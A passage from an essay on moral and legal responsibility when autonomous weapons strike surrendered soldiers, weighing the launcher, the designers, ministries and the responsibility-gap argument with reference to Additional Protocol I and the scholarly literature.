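We may excuse the officer who fired the torpedo partly because of the timing and partly because we imagine that he had nothing better to fire. If he had a second torpedo that he could have steered away after launch, but fired the first because it was nearer the tube, the sinking looks less like pure misfortune.

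### When the launcher has done everything right

Requiring the launcher to check for surrender does not guarantee that somebody will be to blame whenever a surrendered soldier dies. We could blame a launcher who did not look, looked carelessly, ignored signs of surrender, or fired a weapon he knew would take too long to arrive. If he did none of these things, he did what was required of him, even though the soldier died.

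Wars between human soldiers already produce deaths for which no one is held responsible. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, a 2025 reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, describes his view that a mistaken strike by an autonomous weapon is no different from a soldier's honest mistake, which the law treats as an accident and not a crime. Heller would worry only if autonomous weapons caused more of these deaths than human soldiers do. The reply accepts that such gaps in accountability already exist, but denies that they are inevitable or that anyone can cleanly compare the two kinds of warfare. For a weapon that flies for only a few minutes, Heller seems to have the stronger argument. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and few people think someone must be to blame for every death from a shell fired in good faith.

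Official promises that people will remain responsible for AI can obscure this point. In *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, the Lieber Institute suggests that such a principle seems to change the standard for judging decisions in war once AI is involved. If the principle means that somebody must have done wrong whenever an autonomous weapon kills a protected person, it is stricter than the standard for torpedoes and shells, and Sparrow's argument does not support it.

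Still, calling the officer who sank the ship "blameless" may let him off too easily. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that commanders never have a clean option, because every option does harm that leaves some moral residue. This includes refusing to use AI, since a commander who picks a slower, less discriminating human process because it feels morally safer has accepted harm he could have avoided. On this view, the officer has something to regret, and perhaps something to explain, even though he did nothing wrong. This may be part of what we mean when we call the sinking a tragedy.

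### Article 57: verifying and cancelling

The closest legal counterpart to the launcher's task is the duty to verify in Article 57 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, which lists the precautions an attacker must take. The attacker must do everything feasible to check that the objectives are military, that they are neither civilian nor specially protected, and that the Protocol does not prohibit attacking them. Article 57 is mainly about civilians, but the last condition extends the duty to people who have surrendered, because Article 41 of the same treaty prohibits attacking them.

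How much checking the launcher must do depends on what is "feasible". In *Out of the Loop*, Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) follow the usual reading, "practicable or practically possible", which takes account of both humanitarian and military considerations at the time. Their test is what a reasonable attacker would do. (Both taught international law at the US Naval War College at the time, but were giving their own views.) They think the duty applies fully to autonomous weapons, so an army may not send one in alone if it could reasonably use another sensor that would measurably improve identification. For example, it might first have to send a drone to narrow down where the enemy is. It would not have to do so if the drone would probably be shot down for a small gain in accuracy, or if another operation needed the drone more.

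Schmitt and Thurnher were thinking of civilians whom a weapon might mistake for soldiers, but their reasoning also applies to surrender. If a launcher could get a clear picture of a tank's hatches from a drone overhead and does not look, he or she has not done everything feasible. But even a good picture cannot show a surrender that has not yet happened.

Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack after launch if it "becomes apparent" that the objective is not a military one or is under special protection. A lawyer might question whether this covers surrendered soldiers, since "special protection" usually refers to hospitals, medical staff and the like. That may not matter much, because Article 41 forbids attacking the soldiers anyway, and a launcher who watches them surrender and lets a recallable weapon continue its attack is hard to distinguish from one who shoots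 them.

It is less clear to whom the protection must become apparent. When a soldier aims a rifle, the person who sees the raised hands can also stop the attack. An autonomous weapon may separate seeing the surrender from being able to stop the attack. The launcher might see the surrender on a screen, another soldier nearby might see it, or the weapon's camera might record it without software to interpret the image. In that last case, it would be odd to say that the protection had become apparent, since the image was neither seen by a person nor interpreted by software.

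If the launcher sees the surrender and can abort the strike, he must. If he sees it but cannot abort, no sensible rule would require him to. It is harder to assign responsibility when a launcher could have aborted but stopped watching after launch. It never became apparent to him that the crew was protected, so a literal reading of the rule would excuse him because he looked away. Article 41 helps to hold him responsible, because it also protects people whose surrender the attacker "should" have recognised. The duty to verify arguably helps too, if it lasts for as long as the launcher can still change the outcome.

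By releasing a weapon that nobody can recall, the launcher gives up the chance to cancel the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher make a similar point about weapons that operate under water or through heavy jamming, which may be impossible to adjust after launch. Commanders who know this in advance should recognise that the launch is probably their last chance to exercise judgement. It seems to follow that a launcher who has two suitable munitions available, one with an abort link and one without, needs a reason to fire the one without.

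Article 57 also contains a rule about choosing weapons, but it does not clearly require attackers to prefer a recallable munition. The rule requires them to choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians, and a tank crew are not civilians. Schmitt and Thurnher call it the key to the whole controversy over autonomous weapons, because it would forbid using one where a human-controlled weapon could do the same job with less harm to civilians and no significant risk to its operator. This helps protect civilians but does little for soldiers who surrender. A legal duty to prefer the recallable munition would have to come from the duty to verify or from Article 41, and neither mentions the choice of weapon.

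### Is the answer straightforward?

Some writers think assigning responsibility to the launcher is simple and that critics have invented the difficulty. In 2012 Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that there was no fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility for what a fully autonomous weapon does. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, his 2013 reply to the critics, Michael Schmitt says this conclusion rests on "a false premise". Even if nobody controls a particular strike, somebody programmed the weapon and somebody decided to use it. In his example, an operator who releases a weapon that cannot tell civilians from soldiers into an area where the two are mixed commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, as does any commander who ordered it.

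Schmitt and Thurnher argue that people are never really "out of the loop". They choose when and where to use the weapon and what settings to give it, so people still make the judgements the law requires about a target, though they may have to make them earlier than they used to.

Schmitt's argument is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that a weapon's autonomy removes human responsibility, but it applies less well to surrender than to his own example. In that example, the civilians are already in the area when the operator releases the weapon, and the operator can find that out. A surrender may not happen until later. Schmitt's reasoning would apply directly to releasing a munition at a unit whose soldiers are already coming out with their hands up. If the soldiers were still fighting at launch, his reasoning shows only that the launcher must answer for the decision to launch, which may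 have been a good one.

Schmitt and Thurnher seem to accept this limit. They promise accountability for "recklessness or criminal misuse", and a careful launcher is guilty of neither. They also concede that using the weapon generally becomes less reasonable the longer it operates after a person last programmed it, which is significant for munitions that search for hours.

Sparrow cites Schmitt, along with Lokhorst and van den Hoven (2012) in *Responsibility for military robots*, as authorities who consider it straightforward to attribute responsibility. On this view, people who talk about a responsibility gap are crediting robots with a mysterious kind of moral agency. That criticism seems right for the munition in the vehicle case, which matches a shape and a heat signature and then explodes. Nobody would blame the munition, and calling its target selection a "choice" does not excuse the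 launcher.

According to the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, Lokhorst and van den Hoven also suggest that after a robot does something unacceptable, people could adjust its program to prevent a repeat. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), Champagne and Tonkens object that this still leaves nobody answerable for the first killing. They are surely right that the change, though worth making, would leave a dead crew's families not knowing who was responsible.

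### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens want somebody to be answerable even when the ordinary ways of assigning responsibility fail. They are responding to Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an argument about who could answer for a robot's war crimes, and they take up its scenario of a robot that attacks a clearly surrendering platoon. They propose what they call a "blank check". A person of high standing, such as a president or general, would agree publicly and in advance to take the blame and punishment for whatever the robots did. Accepting these terms would be a condition of holding the office.

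They compare the officer who signs to a ship's captain, who takes the blame for his officers' conduct even when nobody can trace it to anything he did. An agreement links the officer to the robots' actions, much as a word refers to a thing because people have agreed that it does. They admit that this arrangement resembles scapegoating, but say that informed consent makes it fair. If somebody forced the officer to sign, that person would arguably be responsible instead. The officer would also get the credit when the robots behaved well.

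Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse using these robots, and their proposal is appealing partly because it might discourage armies from using them. An officer who expects to be punished for a robot's conduct will want good evidence about how it behaves. If no officer will accept that responsibility, the army should not deploy the robot. Champagne and Tonkens suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept it.

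*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) considers a related idea, "advance control directives". People would use a contract to authorise a system's actions in advance, for operations that are too fast or too slow to control as they happen. Unlike the blank cheque, which settles who is responsible when a system does something terrible, the contract would set out what the system may do.

One objection is that accepting blame does not make a person blameworthy. A mother who offers to take the blame for her son's burglary is still not guilty of it. Whether someone deserves blame depends on what they did, what they knew and what they could have avoided, and signing a document after the robots have been built changes none of these. Champagne and Tonkens anticipate this objection. They reply that it assumes a person must have helped cause an act to be responsible for it, and that automated warfare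 may be a good place to give up that assumption.

The officer's consent does not seem enough to justify punishing him. It may explain why he cannot complain about being punished, but it does not explain what he is being punished for. If he checked the robots thoroughly and had every reason to expect them to work properly, punishing him satisfies the demand that somebody suffer without identifying anything he did wrong.

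The proposal is easier to defend if it claims only that an officer who signs takes on obligations. People can do this by agreeing to them, so he may owe the victims' families an explanation, or his country a resignation, whether or not he was at fault. The comparison with the captain supports this weaker version. It seems reasonable to make captains answer for their crews' misconduct in large part because they train and supervise the crews and can often prevent it. When a captain could have done nothing, we may still expect him to answer for the ship, but we would hesitate to call him guilty.

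The munition in the vehicle case hardly needs a blank cheque. Champagne and Tonkens intend the cheque only for robots that can choose their own goals but cannot suffer, and they say that programming or activating existing military robots already makes people responsible. The munition does not choose its goals. The person who launched it knew what it would do to anything matching the target profile and released it anyway, so if he deserves blame, it is for that decision rather than for signing a blank cheque.

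### The nearest person to blame

Another objection is that the launcher may be too convenient for armies to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the media coverage of them, and found that blame can fall on a person who had limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

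Her examples, according to the Observer, include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France airliner, and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car. MIT Technology Review reports that she also calls such people a "liability sponge". They can be blamed even when nobody is looking for a scapegoat. Slate's *Why do we blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) points out that US aviation regulations hold pilots responsible, and that courts have consistently upheld this, although a pilot may have only partial control of a highly automated aircraft.

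The launcher of an autonomous weapon could easily end up in the same position. Champagne and Tonkens mention that the US military certifies all equipment in the field as fit for service, which makes the operator solely responsible, rather than the manufacturer. They present this as a helpful simplification. A reader of Elish might see it as a way to ensure that when a certified munition does something unexpected, only the person who launched it can be blamed.

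Defenders of holding the launcher responsible can accept most of the objection that people should not be blamed for what they could not control, because their argument for keeping the weapon on a tight leash asks the launcher to do only what he can control. To have that control, he must see the target well enough to notice a surrender, have time to look, know what the weapon cannot detect, and be free not to fire. An officer watching a single vehicle through a good camera may meet all of these conditions. A junior operator with a blurred picture and ten seconds to carry out an order meets hardly any of them, even if a manual requires him to check for surrender.

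In the second case, more of the responsibility belongs to the commander, who gave the order and arranged for the operator to work in this way. Both count as launchers, so saying "the launcher is responsible" could let all the blame fall on the operator. The blank cheque has an advantage here because it makes somebody senior responsible. Champagne and Tonkens would also let frontline soldiers formally record that they are unwilling to use the robots and so decline a share of the responsibility for them, but it is doubtful how freely a soldier could do this during a war.

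### The vehicle at 15:57

Version one of the vehicle case nearly meets the conditions in which the argument works best. The launcher is watching the only vehicle the munition could strike, and he has to predict only the next three minutes. If his view was good enough to show the turret and hatches, he has met the duty to verify as far as surrender is concerned. When the crew climb out just before 16:00 and nobody can call the munition back, their deaths are a tragedy of the same kind as the sinking of the ship, and the launcher is not to blame.

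Small changes to the facts would alter this verdict. Suppose the hatches were already open at 15:56 and the turret had begun to turn towards the rear. Crews also do these things for other reasons, so the launcher could not be certain that they were surrendering. But if he could have watched for another thirty seconds at no great risk to his own side, he should have, and he would deserve some of the blame for firing at once. Sparrow allows for this situation with his "perhaps".

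Or suppose the munition had an abort link. The launcher's task would then continue until the link could no longer stop the strike. If he saw the crew climb out at 15:59 and did nothing, the check he made at 15:57 would be no defence. If he had turned to another screen, we would have to ask why. He might have had to deal with an attack on his own position, or he might have lost interest after the launch.

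The launcher also needs to understand the munition. Schmitt and Thurnher expect a commander to know more than a weapon's range and blast radius, because he also relies on judgements that other people built into its software. The launcher can allow for the munition's inability to detect the crew only if somebody has told him about it. If the manufacturer's manual implied that the munition would break off its attack when people climbed out of a vehicle, he might reasonably have fired when he would otherwise have waited.

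## The case for holding the designer responsible

The man who launched the munition at 15:57 had to allow for its inability to detect a surrender, but he did not cause that inability. The designers had decided what the munition would respond to long before he received it. "Designers" here includes the ministry that specified the weapon and the company and engineers who built, trained and tested it.

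Four decisions by the weapon's designers matter most. The first is what the specification requires. If a ministry orders a munition that finds armoured vehicles and does not mention crews, the contractor has little reason to fit a sensor that can detect people. The second is the choice of training data. If the company tells its labellers to mark a tank with its crew standing on top only as "tank", the software will learn to treat it like any other tank. The third is the target profile, which may or may not exclude vehicles with a reversed turret and open hatches. The fourth is the abort threshold, meaning how strong the signs of surrender must be before the weapon breaks off its attack.

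Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that people set these weapons' targeting parameters in stages, from design to activation. The person who launches the weapon mostly controls the last stage. He can choose where and when it searches, but by then he cannot add a camera to it.

Designers never see the target, but in other ways they are better placed to prevent a wrongful strike than the person who launches the weapon. They have months or years to work, can run tests, and can refuse to continue without being court-martialed. Their mistakes can also do more harm, because a badly chosen threshold affects every munition of that type, while a careless launch may kill one crew.

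### Setting the threshold

Suppose munitions of one type encounter 1,000 armoured vehicles during a war, and 60 of the crews have surrendered. The software scores each vehicle for signs of surrender, and the munition aborts its attack if the score passes a threshold. The figures in this example are invented.

| Design | Surrendered crews attacked, out of 60 | Lawful attacks lost, out of 940 |
|---|---|---|
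| No detection of surrender | 60 | 0 |
| Permissive threshold: misses 50% of surrenders, wrongly aborts 2% of lawful attacks | 30 | about 19 |
| Cautious threshold: misses 10% of surrenders, wrongly aborts 20% of lawful attacks | 6 | 188 |

Changing from the permissive threshold to the cautious one spares 24 crews but prevents about 169 lawful attacks, or roughly seven for each crew spared. Better sensors might reduce both kinds of error. But once the designers have chosen the sensors and trained the software, they can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other, and they can't use an engineering test to decide whether sparing one crew justifies giving up seven lawful attacks.

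The threshold at which a munition aborts implies a judgement about how bad it is to attack people who have surrendered. Let *p* be the probability that a crew has surrendered, and suppose that attacking a surrendered crew is *k* times as bad as forgoing a lawful attack. Attacking then has an expected loss of *pk* and aborting has an expected loss of 1 − *p*, so the munition should abort whenever *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). That means aborting above a 5 per cent chance of surrender if *k* is 19, but only above 50 per cent if *k* is 1. An engineer who writes the apparently sensible rule "abort if the crew have probably surrendered" has therefore treated killing a surrendered crew as no worse than forgoing a lawful attack, perhaps without noticing.

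Many people will object to making this comparison, because Article 41 does not let an attacker trade a surrendered crew for a number of tanks. That seems right for a soldier who can see the crew's raised hands. But a designer has to accept some rate of error, unless the weapon is to attack almost nothing, and can have that rate examined before accepting it.

The right threshold also depends on how often crews surrender. If only 6 of the 1,000 crews had surrendered, the cautious threshold would spare two or three more of them than the permissive one but prevent about 179 more lawful attacks, or about 75 for each extra crew spared. The designer does not know how common surrender will be, because an army might use the munition at the start of an offensive or on the last day of a siege. The designer could therefore let the person launching the munition adjust the threshold. That person would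 then be responsible for the setting they chose, and the designer for the default, the range of settings available, and a clear explanation of what each one means.

### Who should choose

Engineers usually decide how reliable a system must be by using a standard, which somebody has to set. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) call the required reliability a system's "tolerance level". Setting it means weighing the cost of building the system against its value, the expected harm from its failures, and how these costs and harms are distributed among different people. The distribution is very uneven in the case of surrender, because the attacking army gains from every lawful strike, while the risk of a missed surrender falls on enemy soldiers who never agreed to it.

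An engineer knows best what the sensors and software can do, and has a duty to report it honestly. But that expertise doesn't give the engineer authority to decide how many surrendered people an army may kill by mistake. An engineer who leaves the threshold for recognizing surrender at the software's default value, because nobody has specified another, is still making that decision.

A company has authority over its product, but the need to sell it creates a stronger incentive to prevent aborted attacks than to prevent attacks on people who have surrendered. A munition that aborts a lawful attack during a sales demonstration looks broken, while one that would attack a surrendered crew looks fine unless the demonstration includes a surrender.

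The defence ministry has the best claim to choose the weapon's tolerance level. It acts for the state that must obey the law of war, and in a democracy it answers to elected politicians. It isn't impartial, because it wants the tanks destroyed and the crews belong to the enemy. Simpson and Müller give public authorities the task of testing and licensing technologies that impose risks on people without their consent, and conclude that governments are responsible for regulating the design and manufacture of these weapons. A ministry that buys a weapon and sets its tolerance level is an imperfect regulator, so it would help if somebody outside the project examined the figures.

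If the ministry chooses badly, the engineers who carry out its choice may share the blame. Simpson and Müller think that an engineer who builds a bridge to the legal standard can escape responsibility for its collapse if he is "permissibly ignorant" that the standard is too low. An engineer who has seen his software miss half the surrenders in a test can't use this excuse, because he knows the standard is too low.

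SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that states disagree about whether a machine may judge who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). One group treats this as a technical question and thinks nobody needs to supervise a weapon that can predictably make the judgement accurately and as its user intends. The other group thinks such judgements depend on values and context, which designers cannot build into a weapon however good the technology becomes. On the second view, even the cautious threshold does not fulfil the attacker's duty, because a person still has to judge whether the crew have surrendered. But on this view too, a designer who delivers a weapon that gives nobody the chance to make that judgement has arguably done something wrong.

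### The legal review of new weapons

A lawyer should examine many of these decisions before the weapon reaches the person who will launch it. Article 36 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977* requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The duty binds only states that have joined the Protocol, because it is not part of customary law. According to Bo and colleagues, the governments discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations have nonetheless recognised that these reviews are important.

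Each state reviews its own weapons. Article 36 does not specify whether a single lawyer or a committee should carry out the review, and practice varies. SIPRI reports that some states put technical experts on the committee and others consult them separately. A state that imports a weapon may find it harder to get the necessary expertise than the state that developed it. No international body oversees the results, and states have not agreed on how to conduct a review.

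SIPRI argues that the reviewer of an autonomous weapon needs to consider its sensors, hardware, software and payload, and how they interact with each other and with the expected surroundings. The type and volume of data behind the target recognition software also matter, because they help to show what the weapon can and cannot detect. A reviewer who checked all this would soon find that the munition in the vehicle case detects only shape and heat.

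It is less clear whether the reviewer would have to act on it. States disagree about whether a review should apply the rules on conducting attacks, which include the ban on attacking people who have surrendered. On the narrower view, which SIPRI associates with the United States among others, most weapons can be used lawfully or misused, and the user is responsible for obeying those rules. The reviewer would mainly ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether anyone can direct it at a specific military objective. The munition would probably pass because it finds tanks.

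In the Netherlands' wider view, a reviewer should forbid or at least limit a weapon's use unless satisfied that the state can use it within the rules on attacks. A reviewer taking this view might approve the munition for a three-minute flight towards a vehicle under observation, but not for a ten-hour search.

Even then, the reviewer would have no agreed error rate to apply. Bo and colleagues ask whether an autonomous weapon that fails to identify its target 5 per cent of the time is indiscriminate, and conclude that nobody can fully answer this in the abstract. The law is no clearer about a weapon that attacks 30 of every 60 surrendered crews. A careful reviewer can therefore use Article 36 to catch a weapon that cannot recognise surrender, but is not certain to reject it.

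A review can still help settle responsibility afterwards. If the reviewer recorded that the munition could not detect surrender and the ministry approved ten-hour searches anyway, the ministry cannot claim it did not know. If the company gave the reviewer misleading test results, much of the blame moves back to the company.

### When the designer disclosed the limitation

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame a weapon's designers or programmers only if they were negligent. The possibility that the weapon will attack the wrong targets may be an "acknowledged limitation of the system". He argues that if the manufacturer has made this clear to whoever buys or deploys the weapon, the people who send it into battle anyway become responsible.

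The designer has a good defence in version one of the vehicle case if the manufacturer wrote in the manual that the munition cannot detect surrender and that someone must watch the target until launch. The launcher then had what he needed to use it properly. Many useful tools are dangerous outside their limits, and we don't usually blame the maker when a well-informed user ignores those limits.

But a disclosure works only if it reaches someone who can act on it. A warning in a contract may reach the procurement office but never the launcher. The disclosure must also be specific. A launcher learns almost nothing from "performance may vary in combat conditions", but if he reads "in testing, the munition attacked half of the crews who surrendered", he knows that he must check for himself. According to Bo and colleagues, users are entitled to assume that those who worked on a weapon before them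 acted in good faith, for example by developing it in line with the official testing criteria and the guidance in the manual. The launcher's and the designer's excuses therefore both depend on what the manufacturer disclosed.

Advertising can defeat the purpose of disclosing a weapon's limitations. Sparrow (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, remarked that there is often an "enormous gap" between what arms manufacturers claim for a system and what it does. Suppose a company sells the munition as a way to hunt vehicles all day without an operator, but states deep in the manual that an observer must check every target for surrender. Nobody can follow that instruction while using the weapon as advertised, so the company has disclosed the limitation knowing that its customers will ignore it.

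Disclosure does not make a bad design reasonable, either. If a cheap camera would have prevented most of the wrongful strikes, the designers should have a good reason for leaving it out. A ministry that understood this and ordered the cheaper version would share the blame, and might deserve most of it, but it would be to blame as one of the weapon's designers.

### When nobody foresaw the failure

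Sparrow considers another objection more important, which is that a weapon that learns from its experience and surroundings may make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He argues that holding them responsible for those choices would be like holding parents responsible for what their children do after leaving their care.

The objection has little force in the vehicle case, because the munition has not learned anything and its failure is entirely predictable. It will attack any surrendered crew whose vehicle matches the target profile. Even a weapon that does look for surrender may fail at a predictable rate. In the invented example, the designers who chose the cautious threshold could predict that it would miss about one in ten surrendered crews, though not which six. They can be responsible for accepting that risk without knowing whom it will kill.

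A harder version of the objection draws on the theory of "normal accidents", which Bo and colleagues describe. On this theory, accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Designers may be unable to estimate how often a system will fail, and some failures may escape every test. Some writers think war is so unstructured that autonomous weapons are bound to behave unpredictably, however well designed.

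A designer may well not be to blame for a particular failure that they had no reason to expect. Suppose a weapon's software recognises raised hands reliably in snow, smoke and darkness, but fails when a surrendering crew's reflective blankets interfere with its thermal camera. If the designers tested it widely and had no reason to think of blankets, it is hard to blame them for the first such death. They would be to blame for later ones if they learned of the problem and did nothing.

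Designers also choose how much unpredictability to accept, since they can freeze the software before delivery or let it keep changing in the field. Some government representatives told Bo and colleagues that their states would never deploy an autonomous weapon that continued to learn in this way. If a company builds such a weapon and can no longer predict its behaviour, that is partly the result of the company's own decision. The comparison with parents fails here because children are supposed to become independent, whereas nobody had to make the weapon independent.

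Bo and colleagues suggest that engineers could list possible failures during development and classify them, for instance as accidents or errors, though they warn that this becomes harder as weapons become more complex. Even an incomplete list would be useful, because it would show whether the designers had missed an obvious failure, such as an anti-tank munition attacking a crew that has surrendered.

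### When many people contributed

A weapon may have no single designer. Programmers, engineers and data labellers may work for different companies, at different times and for different purposes, and commanders may change the weapon's parameters after delivery. For example, one team might choose a thermal camera because it works at night, another might adapt a commercial vehicle detector, and a third might write the attack software assuming that somebody else is dealing with surrender. Each team may do its job well and still help produce a weapon that attacks surrendered crews.

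SIPRI describes a similar dispute about spreading responsibility along the chain of command. Critics worry that this leaves nobody fully responsible. Defenders reply that armed forces already make decisions in layers, and that this is acceptable if everyone knows who decides what, people can foresee and manage the weapon's effects, and an investigator can trace each decision to the person who made it.

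The defenders' conditions would also suit a development project. The contributors are not equally responsible, and we can usually say why. A labeller who marks images as instructed has much less control over the result than the manager who left surrender out of the list of labels. Somebody approved the threshold, even if dozens of people wrote the software around it. If nobody thought about surrender, whoever was assigned to make sure that the teams' work fitted together and met the law is responsible for the failure. If the company assigned nobody to do that, its senior managers are to blame for running a weapons project that way.

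Ministries could make this easier by requiring a named official to sign off the weapon's ability to recognise surrender, along with its measured error rates, before accepting delivery. That official would have the task of asking whether the weapon can recognise surrender, a task nobody had in the project with three teams. Signing would not make the official guilty of whatever happened later, and criminal liability for programmers would need much more than this.

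### When the weapon is old

An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post argues that engineers cannot be held criminally responsible for a system they handed over decades ago. It reports that 35 years passed between the start of work on Israel's Arrow missile-defence system and its first operational use. Yet the article still leaves the manufacturer with some responsibility, because it would attribute an autonomous weapon's actions first to the state, and then to the manufacturer and the soldiers who used it.

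A weapon's age is a good excuse for a designer who failed to anticipate new ways of surrendering. A designer in 1990 could hardly have foreseen that soldiers would surrender to small drones by holding up written messages. But soldiers were already surrendering by raising their hands, so the designer of a munition that ignored raised hands would not have that excuse.

As conditions change, more of the responsibility passes to the people who keep the weapon in service. Bo and colleagues report some agreement that a state should repeat its legal review when a modification changes a weapon's behaviour in a way that affects how the law applies. States have not settled how to identify such a modification, and an army might change how it uses a weapon without modifying it. For example, an army that moves an old munition from an empty desert to a besieged town makes it more likely to encounter people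 surrendering, even if every component is the same.

A company that still sends software updates to a weapon can correct a fault it discovers after delivery, and if it chooses not to, it is making a new decision. Commanders also have duties regarding updates. Bo and colleagues cite the view that a commander could be negligent for failing to install an available update that he knew would make the weapon more accurate.

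### Sorting failures by cause

Simpson and Müller show how to divide responsibility by imagining that a bridge collapses. If someone drove a seven-ton lorry over it despite a sign setting a five-ton limit, the driver is responsible. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If the engineer met a legal standard that was too low, responsibility may lie with the public. And if the bridge fell in a once-in-300-years flood, perhaps nobody is responsible, because the money needed to make it strong enough would have done more good elsewhere.

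The same approach works for weapons that strike people who have surrendered.

| Cause of the strike | Example | Who answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | A faulty batch of cameras stops the munition detecting people | The manufacturer, and any inspector who should have noticed |
| Concealed limit | The company knows that the munition misses half of all surrenders but advertises reliable detection | The company |
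| Standard too low | The ministry demands the permissive threshold and the company meets it openly | The ministry |
| Use outside stated limits | The manual permits a five-minute search under observation, and the launcher orders ten hours | The launcher |
| Failure within a reasonable standard | A well-tested munition, used correctly, misses a rare signal | Possibly nobody |

Bo and colleagues add that using a weapon outside the circumstances authorised in its legal review or manual can be evidence of what the user knew or intended. That makes the fourth row easier to prove than the others. But the person launching the weapon may exceed those limits because the screen displayed "target confirmed" in green without showing that the munition had not checked for surrender. Confusing interfaces and people's tendency to trust automated systems can keep users from noticing a risk, and the designer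 is responsible for the interface.

It can be difficult to tell a defect from a tolerable failure after a single strike. Simpson and Müller make this point with the malaria drug mefloquine, which sometimes causes hallucinations. One patient's hallucinations do not show that the drug is worse than it ought to be, because that depends on how many other people have taken it without trouble. Similarly, an investigator cannot tell from the death of one surrendered crew whether the munition fails to recognise 10 per cent of surrenders or 50 per cent. The investigator would need records from many encounters, including those in which the munition aborted its attack.

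Designers decide whether a weapon records its decisions. The Jerusalem Post article recommends building in the ability to track those decisions and investigate every action, and Bo and colleagues agree that digital logs could help investigators trace conduct to particular people. A munition usually destroys itself when it strikes, so it would have to transmit its log beforehand, which may be impossible under jamming. If the designers could have provided a log and did not, they should not benefit from the uncertainty about whether their design was at fault.

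In version two of the vehicle case, we would want to see the manual and the legal review before blaming anyone. If they allowed the munition to search only under observation, the person who launched it at 06:00 broke those limits and is the first person to question. If the ministry had approved ten-hour searches knowing that the munition could not detect surrender, that person was using the weapon as intended, and much of the blame for the crew's deaths belongs to the people who designed and approved it.

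## The case that nobody is responsible, and the replies to it

Someone who says that nobody is responsible for the crew's deaths could mean that everybody did what they should have done and the crew died anyway, which would make the deaths an accident of war. Or they could mean that somebody ought to be to blame but nobody meets the conditions for blame, which would be a responsibility gap. An accident calls for regret, and perhaps compensation, but is not much of a reason to ban a weapon, whereas a gap that an army could foresee might be a reason not to use the weapon at all.

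Version one of the vehicle case supports the claim that the deaths were an accident. The person who launched the munition checked the target and knew from the manual what the munition could not detect, and the crew surrendered only in the last three minutes before the strike. Nobody is to blame, and there is no reason to think somebody should be, just as nobody is to blame when a ship surrenders too late to escape a torpedo.

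In version two, it is hard to call the deaths an accident, because anyone who knows that the munition cannot detect crews and that it spends ten hours searching can predict that it may strike a crew who have surrendered. It is also hard to say that nobody meets the conditions for blame, because either somebody approved searches of that kind or the person who launched the munition exceeded its limits. None of these people knew which crew would die, but they can still be blamed, just as a man who leaves a loaded gun in a playground can be blamed without knowing which child will find it.

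A responsibility gap is more plausible when a weapon's behaviour changes after delivery. In a third version of the case, the army uses reusable armed drones that share data and keep learning. When they arrive, they can recognise a crew standing on a vehicle with raised hands, and in tests they nearly always hold fire. The enemy then starts putting mannequins with raised arms on working tanks. The drones spare these tanks, the tanks later open fire, and the software adjusts until it gives raised arms little weight. At 16:00 a drone attacks the crew in our example. We would blame a pilot who saw the same men and fired, but no engineer wrote the rule the drone followed, and the launcher did not know that the rule had changed.

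### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced that term for cases like this, though his examples are mostly civilian. He starts from the premise that people are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and can freely choose between alternatives based on those facts (the control condition).

Ordinary machines fit these conditions well. The operating manual describes what a machine will do, and in Matthias's view this transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. Even a candle has an implicit manual. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to do that.

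Matthias then imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm. The technician has too little control to be responsible, and nobody else is responsible either. Society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

In Matthias's next example, the vehicle learns by storing images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose its route. It falls into a hole again, but the operator did not send it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was suitable and correctly written, and that the vehicle was relying on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias concludes that the usual ways of assigning responsibility fail here because nobody has enough control over what the machine does.

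He thinks programmers lose control by degrees. An older "expert system" stores its knowledge as explicit rules, which a programmer can read and correct. A neural network stores what it has learned in the strengths of many connections, so people can test it but cannot look up what it contains or what is missing. A system that uses reinforcement learning tries out actions while in use and adjusts to the results, so some errors are unavoidable. A lift that learns this way might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour while it learns a better schedule, but the errors of a weapon that learns this way may harm people.

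Matthias says society must either give up machines that learn or face a responsibility gap. He considers the first option unrealistic, since simpler programs cannot explore planets, control traffic or diagnose disease. His argument is much less convincing for weapons, because an army could freeze the part of the software that recognises surrender and still let its drones learn better routes.

Matthias also calls the loss of one Mars vehicle in a sandstorm an accident, though nobody had enough control there either, and it is not obvious why learning makes the loss of the other vehicle more troubling. He mentions in a note that a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising the dangers, but sets this aside as a different point. It seems to be the main point for weapons, because even if a ministry has no control over which crew a drone attacks, it may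 have complete control over whether to buy drones that can unlearn the signs of surrender.

### Ruling out the programmer, the commander and the machine

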